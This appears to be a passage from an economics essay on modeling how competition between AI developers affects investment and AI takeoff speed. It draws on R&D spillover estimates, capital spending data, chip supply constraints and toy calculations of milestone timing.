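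Competition also raises the one-year interest rate from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe. Lenders demand higher interest because owning capital gives a claim on future AI labor and lending money does not. But the return on capital falls because there is so much of it. If shares in AI companies also gave this claim, the companies could raise money cheaply by selling shares but would pay a lot to borrow.

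Maresca admits that the savings rates are extreme and that real households would probably respond less. Most people do not hold the forecasts used in the model, and everyone in it starts with the same wealth and beliefs. Making control of AI depend more strongly on wealth, by raising λ from 1 to 4, increases the highest interest rate only from 16.3% to 18.5%.

Maresca's model has no implications for takeoff speed because AI arrives at a date that nobody can influence, even by saving 80% of output. In a takeoff model, some of those savings would pay for chips and research, and AI would arrive sooner. But Maresca's households save the most before AI arrives, so their savings would mainly make takeoff start earlier rather than make it shorter.

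### Growth models without rivals

Two recent papers examine the link between AI progress and investment more fully, but leave out competition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without an outside increase in researchers or computing power. This could happen if better AI speeds up research on algorithms, or if it earns more money, which pays for more chips and so for even better AI.

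The second loop needs an investment rule. Cunningham and colleagues assume that annual investment in computing power grows in proportion to output, so 1% more output leads to 1% more investment. They note that output can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. On its own, the loop through chips for training keeps accelerating if

(% more output from 1% more capability) × (% more capability from 1% more training chips) × (% more investment from 1% more output) > 1

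Their assumption that investment grows in proportion to revenue sets the last term to 1, but rivalry could change it. Suppose the first two terms multiply to 0.6. Under their assumption, the product of all three terms is also 0.6, and progress through this loop slows over time. If firms afraid of falling behind raised investment by 2% for every 1% of extra revenue, the product would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. They could do this only as long as investors were willing to cover the growing difference between spending and revenue.

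Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main estimate because they expect it to work more slowly than AI's help with research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating. A rough estimate based on engineers' reports is about 9%, though the figure seems to be rising. The threshold can be used to judge whether progress would accelerate, but not how long takeoff would last.

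*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years, a sign that the model must break down before then. Neither loop involves rivalry between firms, so the result can't show whether competition would shorten or lengthen that time.

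### A precedent from climate economics

In the 1990s, most climate economists' models had a single decision-maker for the whole world, much like GATE. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, 1996) divides the world into regions with their own economies. It compares the outcome when the regions cooperate with the outcome when each region chooses the climate policy that is best for itself, given what the others do.

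Regions that cooperated cut emissions much more than regions that acted alone. In both cases, the cuts varied widely between countries. Rich countries could lose the most from cooperating.

The reason is that a region acting alone counts only the damage it suffers. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide and a region bears 20% of it, that region will pay up to $10 to avoid emitting the ton, while cooperating regions would pay up to $50. Gan's labs behave the same way when each counts only a third of the catastrophe risk.

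Nordhaus and Yang used the same climate and regional economies in both cases, so the difference in emissions came from how the regions made decisions. The same method would work well for AI, because replacing only the planner in GATE would isolate the effect of competition.

Their work is also a reason to be careful about assuming that firms are identical. A region that bears half of the world's climate damage has far more reason to cut emissions than one that bears a twentieth. Similarly, an AI company with most of the market has less revenue to take from rivals than a small one does, so firms of different sizes would respond differently to the same opportunity. A model with four equal firms could miss these differences.

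Regions that act alone emit too much because their emissions mainly harm other regions. The direction of this climate result does not carry over to AI, where spillovers and business stealing could make investment too high or too low. The set of regions also stays fixed throughout the simulation, whereas AI companies can enter the market, merge or run out of money during a takeoff.

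## Setting the numbers: returns to research and actual AI spending

In the one-period example, the capture rate determined whether four firms spent far less than a planner or almost twice as much. There are few direct measurements of this rate for AI, but modelers can start with economists' decades of estimates of how much companies gain from their own research and how much others gain from it.

### How economists separate spillovers from rivalry

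One company's research can affect another through both spillovers and business stealing, so comparing research budgets with profits shows only the net effect. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close companies are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and in the product market, based on the industries they sell in. Two companies that use similar technology but sell different products can learn from each other without competing for customers.

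Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 listed US firms instead of 705, and with data up to 2015 instead of 2001. They start from the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 technology classes. If a and b are two firms' shares in a class, then

closeness = Σ(a × b) ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

The result is 1 for firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for firms with no overlap. It is 0.71 if one firm splits its patents evenly between two classes and the other has all its patents in one of them. The same formula applied to sales by industry measures how close firms are in the product market.

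For each firm, they then calculate two totals of all other firms' accumulated research, one weighted by each kind of closeness. The table converts their main estimates into the effect of a 10% rise in each total.

| Outcome for the firm | 10% more research by firms with similar technology | 10% more research by product market rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to fixed assets | +3.1% | −0.8% |
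| Patents, weighted by citations | +2.7% | −0.8% |
| Sales from the same inputs | +2.3% | no clear effect |
| Research spending relative to sales | +1.2% | +0.5% |

These correlations could arise even if firms learned nothing from each other, because a surge in demand for a technology would raise the research and market value of every firm that uses it. Lucking and colleagues therefore also used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to demand. With this method, the estimated effect of similar firms' research on market value falls by about two thirds, while the effect of rivals' research barely changes.

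### What a dollar of research returns

To calculate returns, they multiply these effects by the ratio of a typical firm's output to its stock of research, which is 2.345:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The 0.015 measures how much a firm's research raises its own output, and the 0.231 measures how much that research raises the output of firms with similar technology. The 0.086 is the damage to rivals' market value. Half of this damage counts as a private gain because the calculation assumes half comes from lost output and half from lower prices.

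Society gains about four times as much as the firm from the firm's research. Bloom and colleagues earlier found a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%, but that is a ratio of less than three.

Most of the private return in the newer estimate is business stealing. Of the 13.6%, 3.5 percentage points come from the firm's own higher output and 10.1 are taken from its rivals. In terms of the firms' problem, spillovers are 54.2 points, far more than the 10.1 points of business stealing. The calculation measures output by sales, so it largely omits users' gain.

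The private return depends heavily on how much of the rivals' damage is assumed to come from lost output rather than lower prices. If all of it came from lost output, the private return would be 23.7% and the ratio 2.4. If all of it came from lower prices, the private return would be 3.5% and the ratio 16. The formula also treats every firm as having the same sales, research and links to other firms.

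### Reasons to doubt the match with AI

The method can separate spillovers from rivalry only if some firms use similar technology but sell different products, or the reverse. Among the firms that Lucking and colleagues studied, the correlation between the two totals was only 0.43. The leading AI developers use similar technology and sell similar products, so a sample of them would show only the net effect. A better sample might include companies that train large models for a different market, such as drug discovery.

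Among pharmaceuticals, computer hardware and medical devices, the 2013 study found the largest rivalry effects in pharmaceuticals, perhaps because drug companies often develop close substitutes for a successful drug. AI developers that follow each other with similar chatbots and coding tools may resemble drug companies more than they resemble the average firm in the sample.

A stock market boom can also distort the estimates. Between 1995 and 2004, the positive effect of similar firms' research on a firm's market value was 48% larger than in the late 1980s, and the negative effect of rivals' research was 38% smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy firms during the dot-com boom. An estimate based on AI companies' current share prices might understate rivalry for the same reason.

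The sample is also limited to listed US firms with patents, while some AI developers are private companies that keep their methods secret. It leaves out what foreign companies learn. Most important for a takeoff model, it measures research, whereas AI companies also spend heavily on chips. Chips do not spill over to rivals as algorithms do, so applying the fourfold gap to the whole AI budget would probably overstate spillovers.

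Returns measured at ordinary levels of research may not hold during takeoff. Lucking and colleagues show that in a simple semi-endogenous growth model, the social return to research is proportional to the growth rate of ideas divided by research's share of output. If that share rose fivefold and the growth rate of ideas only doubled, the social return would fall by 60%.

### Whether markets do too much research

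Firms can also waste research money by duplicating each other's work. Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built a growth model that combines this duplication with users' gains, spillovers and business stealing. With realistic inputs, firms in the model usually do too little research overall, and the exceptions involve heavy duplication.

That exception matters for AI. If four developers each spend $1 billion on the same experiment and keep the result secret, they have spent $4 billion on knowledge that one of them could have produced for $1 billion. If fast growth raised interest rates, the benefits to researchers ten years from now would also have a lower present value, so they would offset less of the waste from duplication today.

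GATE's settings imply severe duplication or congestion in software research. With λ at 0.14, the last dollar speeds up research by only 14% as much as the average dollar. A firm that expects its money to be as productive as the average would overestimate its contribution by a factor of seven. If λ of 0.14 also described the value of research, then under the one-period formula four firms would together spend as much as the planner at a capture rate of 18%.

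Denicolò and Zanchettin point out that research-driven growth models can produce too much or too little research. They examine congestion in research and monopoly pricing as well as business stealing. Finding ideas now can also make later ideas more expensive to find, and a firm has little reason to take that into account. A modeler who tests for overinvestment by raising only the capture rate would miss these causes.

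### The share innovators keep

The capture rate has to be estimated separately because the ratio of private to social returns also reflects spillovers and business stealing. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarizes William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in nonfarm businesses after the Second World War.

Two numbers produce this estimate. Innovators at first receive about 7% of the value they create, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. If the social benefit stays constant and continues indefinitely, the innovator's share of its present value is

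7% × r ÷ (r + 20%)

where r is the discount rate. A rate of 9% gives 2.2%.

At that capture rate, four firms in the one-period example would spend about 0.15% of the planner's amount. Nordhaus's figure covers innovation across the economy, including small improvements that anyone can adopt. An AI developer can charge for each use of its model and keep the weights private, so its initial share could be much higher. But competition could also shrink that share much faster.

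Investors can badly misjudge the capture rate. Nordhaus considered an example in which information technology companies' productivity growth rose from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If those companies captured 90% of the gains, their total market value would have increased by $6 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. But 90% is about 40 times the share innovators had usually captured. Investors in AI could be making the same mistake, in which case a model where firms know their true capture rate would predict less spending than actually occurs.

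### How fast rivals catch up

Epoch estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. This gap gives a rough upper limit on how long ideas take to spread, since open developers could hardly be only four months behind if they needed years to learn what the leaders know.

Suppose a follower makes progress only by copying and closes its gap with the leader at a continuous rate k per year. When both advance at the same speed, the follower is 1 ÷ k years behind. A four-month delay requires a k of 3, which would close 95% of a fixed gap in a year. The earlier example, in which firms closed half the gap each year, implies a delay of about 17 months.

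The true rate of copying is probably slower, since open developers also do their own research and buy their own chips. Some of their progress may come from training on the outputs of closed models, which transfers abilities without revealing how the leader achieved them. The four-month figure also measures what models can do, while the copying rule in a takeoff model applies to software efficiency.

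Rapid imitation could greatly reduce the leader's revenue. If revenue from each model faded at a rate of 3 per year, the leader would receive only 3% of the model's long-run value at a 9% discount rate, even if it captured all the value the model produced on the first day. Revenue could fade more slowly, because customers may stay for reliability, convenience or the next model. A modeler could test values of k between 0.7 and 3 and let revenue fade more slowly than the technical lead.

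### From measured returns to model settings

In the one-period example, the ratio of a firm's gain from another dollar to society's gain equals the term in brackets, φ(n − 1 + λ) ÷ (nλ). The measured returns estimate that ratio directly, so a modeler can use them without knowing the capture rate. The table uses the one-period formula to calculate the resulting spending as a percentage of the planner's. The studies themselves don't report these percentages.

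| Source of the ratio | Firm's gain ÷ society's gain | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.38 | 29% | 14% | 0.8% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 0.24 | 16% | 6% | 0.07% |
| GATE's default wedge of 8 | 0.125 | 7% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

The result depends more on λ, which sets how quickly returns to research diminish, than on which estimate the modeler chooses. When returns diminish slowly, a small difference in incentives produces a very large difference in spending, because firms must cut their budgets a lot before the last dollar is worth spending.

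Using the ratio directly fixes the balance between spillovers and business stealing, as GATE's wedge does, so adding or removing a firm would have no effect. To capture the effect of competition, the modeler has to derive a capture rate from the ratio. With four firms and λ at 0.5, a ratio of 0.24 implies a capture rate of about 13% if copying does not lead firms to share revenue, 24% if they split half of it equally, and 94% if they split all of it.

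A modeler should therefore choose the capture rate and the sharing fraction together, because combining a 13% capture rate with a high sharing fraction would count the same spillovers twice. Sensitivity tests with no sharing could use capture rates of 2% (Nordhaus's estimate), 13% (from the newer measured returns) and 60% (a case in which four firms slightly overinvest). These studies don't directly support the 60% rate, but leaving it out would mean assuming that rivalry cannot lead to overinvestment.

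### What AI companies are spending

After reporting their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about $410 billion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending will be $765 billion in 2026 and rise to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The $725 billion includes the four companies' capital spending on things other than AI, while the $765 billion covers only AI-related spending but includes more companies.

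| Spending | Continuous growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's world computation after wake-up | 22% | 3.2 years |
| Four companies, 2025 to planned 2026 | 57% | 1.2 years |
| Goldman Sachs estimate, 2026 to 2031 | 15% | 4.7 years |

The companies are expanding far faster than Davidson expected after wake-up. A single year is weak evidence against his rate, which he expected to last for years. Spending also cannot grow by 57% a year for long. Starting from $725 billion, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in less than five years.

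Physical measures suggest slower growth. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is continuous growth of 13% a year, although AI data centers grow faster than the rest, and newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

Capital spending pays for buildings, power equipment and cooling as well as chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, reported $75.2 billion of data center revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. Four quarters at that level would total about $300 billion, or 40% of Goldman Sachs's estimate of capital spending for 2026. Including other companies' chips would raise that share.

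Part of the payment to Nvidia is profit from scarcity, which Wang and Chen call "bottleneck rents". A modeler should remove the effect of rising chip prices from company accounts before comparing them with Davidson's 22%, which is based on the number of chips.

The largest training run costs much less still. If a company buys $90 billion of chips that last four years and uses 30% of them for a four-month run, the run uses up about $2.3 billion of chip life, or 2.5% of the purchase. The company might double its capital spending to serve more customers without making its largest run bigger. A takeoff model therefore needs both a total budget and a rule for dividing chips among research, training and customers.

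### The distance from GATE's prescription

Goldman Sachs's figure of $765 billion for 2026 is about 3% of the $25 trillion that GATE prescribed for 2025. Epoch AI argues that if GATE's prescription is even close to right, talk of a bubble is mistaken. Wang and Chen see a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They think revenue solidly supports chipmakers and other large infrastructure companies, but that some private AI developers, application companies and data center projects are more fragile.

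Both conclusions can be true. A planner might want far more AI investment than anyone is making, while investors in a particular developer overpay because users or competitors will receive most of the benefit.

The gap with GATE is weak evidence about incentives, because in the one-period formula the wedge needed to explain it depends heavily on λ. If the whole gap came from firms capturing less than society gains, the wedge would have to be about 16 with λ at 0.2, about 6 with λ at 0.5, and about 2 with λ at 0.8. The value of 6 lies between the measured ratio of 4 and GATE's default of 8, but this does little to support either number, because the gap has other possible explanations.

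### The same spending for different reasons

High spending could mean that firms fear losing customers to rivals, that they expect AI to be extremely valuable, or both. The next table shows three ways the one-period example can produce total spending of $765 billion. λ is 0.5 in every column, but the expected value of AI differs.

| | Four firms, capture rate 0.8 | Four firms, capture rate 0.3 | One firm, capture rate 0.8 |
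|---|---|---|---|
| Value created | $1.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Firms' revenue | $0.87 trillion | $0.87 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Planner's spending | $0.39 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Firms' spending ÷ planner's | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The two cases with four firms have the same spending, revenue and profit, but firms spend almost twice as much as the planner would in one and less than a third as much in the other. A modeler could not tell the two cases apart from company accounts alone, and would also need to know what AI is worth to users beyond the price they pay.

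Profit is more useful for identifying the third case, because a firm without rivals earns a much larger margin. But most of the revenue from today's data centers is still to come, so outsiders who see the spending can't yet work out the margin.

Cheap capital may also explain the spending. A company with an overvalued share price can raise money on easy terms and build more than rivalry or a realistic forecast would justify. Wang and Chen also warn of circular financing in the industry. In a takeoff model, cheap capital lowers the return that investors require, but that return would rise suddenly if they lost confidence.

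Executives' explanations of their budgets are ambiguous in the same way. A chief executive who says that building too little is riskier than building too much may fear a competitor, or may simply expect demand to exceed supply. A monopolist could make the same claim. A statement that the company would build less if its rivals did would be more informative. Even then, executives have reasons to sound confident to investors and to discourage competitors from expanding.

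### Watching how firms react to each other

A firm's reaction to a rival's unexpected announcement could help distinguish between the explanations. If a developer announced a data center twice as large as investors had expected, the effect on other developers' share prices, and later on their budgets, would depend on why the announcement mattered to them.

| Main effect of the announcement | Other developers' value | Other developers' spending |
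|---|---|---|
| It threatens to take their customers | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| It reveals that AI is worth more than they thought | Rises | Rises |
| It promises ideas they can copy | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| It uses up scarce chips | Falls | Dollars may rise while chips fall |

Spending alone would not be enough to tell the explanations apart, since it can rise in every row. If developers spend more even though the news lowers their value, rivalry or scarcity is a better explanation than good news about AI. Chip prices could then help distinguish rivalry from scarcity. The announcement has to be a surprise, because investors will already have allowed for anything they expected.

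Announcements often combine several of these effects. A change that affects only one firm's costs, such as a local tax break or a delayed power connection, would make a cleaner test because it would alter that firm's plans without revealing anything about the demand for AI. The research studies use tax credits for the same reason.

Firms in those studies react only slightly to rivals. Lucking and colleagues write that a 10% rise in rivals' research goes with 5.4% more research relative to sales, but their coefficient of 0.054 implies about 0.5%. The reaction to a 10% rise was indistinguishable from zero until the mid-1990s and had grown to about 0.8% by 2010 to 2015. If reactions of that size fed back among all firms until they settled, a shared 10% increase in research would become about 11%.

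AI developers may react much more strongly, because each has only a few close rivals. But the one-period example predicts the opposite reaction from the one in the data. With λ at 0.5, a firm whose rivals spend 10% more would cut its own budget by about 12% if there are four firms and about 2% if there are two, because its rivals' spending lowers the return on every dollar. Part of the measured rise, however, could come from rivals reducing a firm's sales.

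A takeoff model that used the same revenue function would have the same error, and firms would slow down when they ought to race. In Lee and Wilde's race, by contrast, each firm spends more when rivals enter. Before running a takeoff model, the modeler could raise one firm's budget by 10% and check whether the other firms respond in a plausible direction and by a plausible amount, instead of assuming the size of the response.

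Slowdowns provide a similar test. AI developers paused some training in 2026, and industry leaders called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress. If rivalry drives spending, a pause at one company should lead the others to spend less, as the labs in Gan's model do. The pause should make little difference if the others spend because they expect high returns regardless of what their rivals do.

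One developer's pause for safety reasons is an imperfect test of whether the others are racing, because it may reveal a danger that every developer faces. The others might then slow down out of caution even if they were never racing. A pause in training also may not reduce capital spending, since companies order chips and build data centers long before they use them.

The calls for coordination are somewhat better evidence. A company that wanted to slow down and did not fear being overtaken could do so alone. If it asks others to slow down too, that suggests it expects to lose something by acting alone, as Gan's labs do. But a leading company might want a shared limit on the pace of development to protect its position, and a company under public pressure might support a limit that it expects never to take effect. Changes in hiring, chip orders and planned training runs after such a call would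 be better evidence about rivalry than the call itself.

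## Running the new rule and reading off takeoff speed

Solving the firms' problem gives a budget for each developer in each year. The modeler runs the takeoff model once with these budgets and once with the old rule, keeping all other settings the same, and compares the dates when the two runs reach the 20% and 100% milestones.

The toy version of Davidson's model is simple enough to work through by hand under the new rule. The takeoff lengths below come from this illustrative arithmetic, not from his full model or GATE.

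In its baseline, the largest training run's growing share of the world's chips closes 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of the gap, and the other 3 take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. Growing chip production supplies about 0.10 of that 0.4, better software about 0.13 and better chips about 0.17.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a small example of the method. It takes its growth rates from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, in which chips and software each improve by 28% a year. Spending on the largest run also grows by 28% a year at first, then by 3% a year once it reaches a limit. Crossing 4 OOMs takes 11 years when spending grows by 28% a year and 15 years when it grows by 3%.

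### Faster growth in spending

Suppose rivalry raises the growth of chip spending from Davidson's 22% to the 77% that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, so the 77% annual increase converts to 57%, or 0.25 OOMs a year. Total speed rises from 0.40 to 0.55 OOMs a year, and takeoff falls from 7.5 years to 5.4. Entering 77% as a continuous rate would give 4.7 years, about nine months too short.

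Spending can't keep growing 77% a year for that long. Four more years at that rate would take the companies' spending from $725 billion to about $7.1 trillion, and 5.4 years would take it to about $16 trillion, well past Davidson's ceiling of about $10 trillion.

If spending reaches the ceiling before takeoff ends, takeoff length depends on how much spending can still grow, and the growth rate stops mattering:

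takeoff length = (3 − OOMs of spending growth left) ÷ 0.304

The 0.304 is the speed from better chips and software alone. Raising spending from $725 billion to $10 trillion is an increase of 1.14 OOMs, so a takeoff that began at today's spending would last 6.1 years. If spending had already reached $3 trillion when takeoff began, only 0.52 OOMs of spending growth would be left and takeoff would last 8.1 years, whether spending grew by 22% or 77% a year. A race that drives up budgets before takeoff therefore leaves less room for spending to grow during takeoff.

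### Higher spending without faster growth

An equilibrium rule can also raise spending by the same factor every year. If developers always spend twice as much as they would have under the old rule, the largest run is 0.3 OOMs bigger each year. If the largest run grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, both milestones come about nine months sooner and takeoff still lasts 7.5 years.

This gives a quick way to read the result of any change in chip spending. Divide spending under the new rule by spending under the old rule at each milestone, and call the ratio m. Then

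years by which a milestone comes sooner = log₁₀(m) ÷ 0.4

A negative answer means that the milestone comes later. Takeoff length changes by the difference between the two answers.

Research budgets must be treated separately because progress depends on all the research done so far. Suppose annual spending on software research has been growing by 25% a year, doubles overnight at the 20% milestone, and then resumes its old growth rate. Cumulative spending is 22% above its previous path after one year and 53% above it after three. If software efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending, takeoff shortens to about 6.7 years.

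If the same jump happens ten years before takeoff, most of the benefit has arrived by the time AI reaches 20%. Both milestones come ten or eleven months sooner, and takeoff length changes by less than a month.

A jump in chip research could matter more. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of cumulative chip research. If annual chip research doubled at the 20% milestone, the toy version would gain about 0.8 OOMs over 7.5 years, and takeoff would shorten to roughly 5.9 years. This probably overstates the effect, because the calculation leaves out the delay between designing better chips and making them, and it assumes that twice the money buys twice the useful research.

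The result is very different in GATE, where doubling the chip research budget adds less than 0.1 OOMs over the same period because a λ of 0.14 makes extra money so unproductive. Epoch calculated this λ by multiplying 0.4, the return to extra research labor, by 0.35, which measures how far extra money increases research labor. The 0.4 comes mainly from data on the chess program Stockfish. With λ at 1, the top of the range Epoch considers, the doubling would add about 0.6 OOMs. A modeler who finds that rivalry over research hardly affects takeoff in GATE should therefore check whether the result holds at a higher λ.

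### Room that early racing uses up

A race before takeoff can also use up the room to increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips. In the baseline, that share can still grow tenfold when AI reaches 20% automation. If developers have already made that increase, AI reaches 20% automation 2.5 years sooner. The full 4 OOMs must then come from more chips, better chips and better software, which takes 10 years instead of 7.5, so full automation arrives on the same date as in the baseline.

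The next table assumes that the share grows by 110% a year until it reaches its limit.

| Room left at the 20% milestone | Takeoff with a gap of 4 OOMs | Takeoff with a gap of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1 OOM | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 OOMs | 5 years | 2.3 years |

At 450% a year, the top of Davidson's range, developers would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in about ten months if there were room to grow that much.

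The *Takeoff speeds report* concludes that scaling up training runs before AI becomes very capable is a sure way to prevent this kind of sudden takeoff. Davidson calls this conclusion counterintuitive. He doesn't recommend scaling up, because bigger runs now might draw investors' attention and bring advanced AI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety work.

It is hard to say how much room there is. For the report, Drew Lohn of the research center CSET estimated that the world's separate graphics processors (the type that AI developers use) could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and that adding the processors in phones and other devices would make the total ten times larger. Davidson thought these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Competing developers might also enlarge the supply by paying chipmakers to switch production from other chips to AI chips, though he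 did not know how hard that would be.

### Four developers, four training runs

If four equal developers train separately, each has a quarter of the chips a single developer could have used, so the largest run is 0.6 OOMs smaller and both milestones come 1.5 years later. Takeoff length is unaffected unless the number of developers changes between the milestones. For example, if one developer led at the 20% milestone but had to split the chips equally with three rivals by full automation, takeoff would last 9 years.

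The full 0.6 OOMs applies to a comparison with GATE, whose planner puts all training computation into one run. It would be wrong to subtract it from Davidson's model, because that model already limits the largest run to about 10% of a year's computation. A developer with a quarter of the world's chips could put 8.3% of a year's computation into one run by using all its chips for four months. That is only 0.08 OOMs below the limit, which amounts to a delay of two or three months.

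A developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by giving its AI more computation for each task, for example to generate many answers and pick the best. Under *GATE*'s default settings, replacing 1 OOM of training takes 2 OOMs of extra computation per task. Making up 0.6 OOMs of training would take about 16 times as much computation per task, so the developer could run far fewer copies of the AI. GATE's planner already uses as much of this substitution as the model allows, so a modeler who adds it only for the competing firms would bias the comparison in their favor.

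Separate developers may also repeat each other's research. If all four keep their results secret and do the same work, each one's software reflects a quarter of total research spending. Software efficiency is then about 0.75 OOMs lower than if they shared everything, which delays both milestones by almost two years. If they repeat only half of their work and share the rest, the delay is about eight months.

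Even these figures may count some duplication twice. Davidson estimates the returns to software research from data on a field where many groups already worked separately, so his estimate includes the duplication that was normal at the time. Only an increase in secrecy or repeated work should slow progress below his baseline.

### When factories cannot keep up

So far, doubling spending has doubled the number of chips bought. But in the short run, developers bidding against each other mostly raise the price of chips. The table shows the effect of doubling every developer's chip budget, depending on how much chipmakers increase production when prices rise.

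| Extra chips produced if the price rises by 10% | Rise in chip price | Rise in chip output | Both milestones come sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 months |
| 3% | 68% | 19% | 2 months |
| 10% | 41% | 41% | 5 months |
| As many as buyers want | 0% | 100% | 9 months |

GATE's adjustment costs correspond to the 3% row once chip spending is high. Epoch allows the exponent in the cost formula to range from 3 to 5, so doubling the budget buys 26% more chips with an exponent of 3 and 15% more with an exponent of 5.

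Rising prices also cancel most of the gain from faster spending growth. Suppose factories can expand by 22% a year at constant prices and respond to higher prices as in the 3% row. If spending grows by 77% a year, chip output grows by about 31% a year (continuously compounded) and the price of a given chip rises by 30% a year. Takeoff then lasts 6.8 years, compared with 5.4 years when chip prices are held fixed.

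Chipmakers respond more over time because high prices pay for new factories, but the factories open about two years later. In a three-year takeoff, a factory ordered at the 20% milestone would add at most about a year of output. A race over chips therefore has the least effect when takeoff is already fast for other reasons.

Until new factories open, AI developers can get more chips by outbidding other users. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the market for AI chips was growing by about 30% a year, which Davidson thought was probably possible because AI chips were displacing others. That source of growth runs out once most production of advanced chips serves AI.

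Chip prices could also directly affect when the milestones are reached, because a task counts as "readily" automated only if automating it is profitable. Davidson estimated that renting enough computation to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. A 68% price rise would raise that to about $17, more than many workers earn. He expected computing costs to fall enough by takeoff that this would rarely matter, but conceded that heavy demand could push them back up.

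### What AI's own research changes

None of these calculations includes AI's help with research. The simplest way to add it is with a rule of thumb from Davidson. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Automating half the tasks therefore at least doubles output, and Davidson thought the increase could be as much as eightfold if there were very many AI workers.

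The example divides the 4-OOM gap into four equal steps, in which AI does on average 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of research tasks. The rule multiplies the progress from research by 1.4, 2, 3.3 and 10 respectively. Chip spending keeps growing at its old rate, and the largest run's share of chips grows by 110% a year until that growth has closed 1 OOM of the gap. Takeoff then lasts 3.0 years instead of 7.5, a speedup close to the 2.5-fold one in Davidson's simulations. The match is partly luck, because the example uses the smallest boost from AI but ignores that research gets harder and that experiments delay it.

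| Change to the baseline | Takeoff without AI research | Takeoff with AI research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Chip spending grows by 77% a year | 5.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Human research yields 25% faster progress | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Developers use up the room for a larger share before takeoff | 10 years | 4.6 years |

The 25% improvement adds 0.25 OOMs a year in the third step instead of 0.075, because AI's help multiplies the effect of extra research. Takeoff is about 16% shorter in both columns, even though everything else moves faster in the right-hand column.

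Chip spending gets no such boost. Faster spending growth adds the same 0.15 OOMs a year with or without AI research, so it shortens takeoff by 28% without AI research but only 14% with it. The difference would be smaller in a model where AI also built chip factories or where faster economic growth raised chip budgets.

Using up the room early has a larger proportional effect, and it now changes the date of full automation too. AI reaches 20% automation two and a half years sooner and starts helping with research then. Full automation comes only about 11 months sooner, so takeoff lasts more than a year and a half longer.

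AI research also makes the timing of a spending increase more important. In Davidson's simulations, chips and software each double in efficiency about every three years when full automation is ten years away. Two years before full automation, the doubling time for each is 1.2 years, and in the final year it is 0.3 years for chips and 0.2 for software. At those speeds, with chip spending growing by 22% a year, a sudden doubling of spending brings full automation forward by roughly a year if it comes ten years before. The gain is about six months if the doubling comes two years before and six weeks if it comes one year before, so a race that starts late in takeoff may be very expensive and barely change the date.

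### Four market outcomes

The cases in the next table use the one-period formula with four firms and λ = 0.5. They hold chip prices fixed and leave out AI research. The first three compare the firms to a planner who follows the toy model's baseline spending path, and assume the largest run grows in proportion to total spending.

| Case | 20% milestone | Full automation | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
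| Low capture rate (0.3) throughout | 1.4 years later | 1.4 years later | No change |
| High capture rate (0.8) throughout | 0.7 years sooner | 0.7 years sooner | No change |
| Capture rate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 during takeoff | 1.4 years later | 0.7 years sooner | Shorter (5.4 years) |
| Winner-take-all race that uses up the room before takeoff | 2.5 years sooner | No change | Longer (10 years) |
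| Winner-take-all race that doubles spending during takeoff | No change | 0.8 years sooner | Shorter (6.7 years) |
| Four firms merge at the 20% milestone | No change | 0.9 years later | Longer (8.4 years) |
| Four firms merge a year before full automation | No change | 0.7 years sooner | Shorter (6.8 years) |

Separate training runs would reverse the result for a high capture rate. The four firms together spend almost twice as much as the planner, but each firm's run is only about half as large as the planner's single run. Both milestones then come about nine months later instead of nine months sooner.

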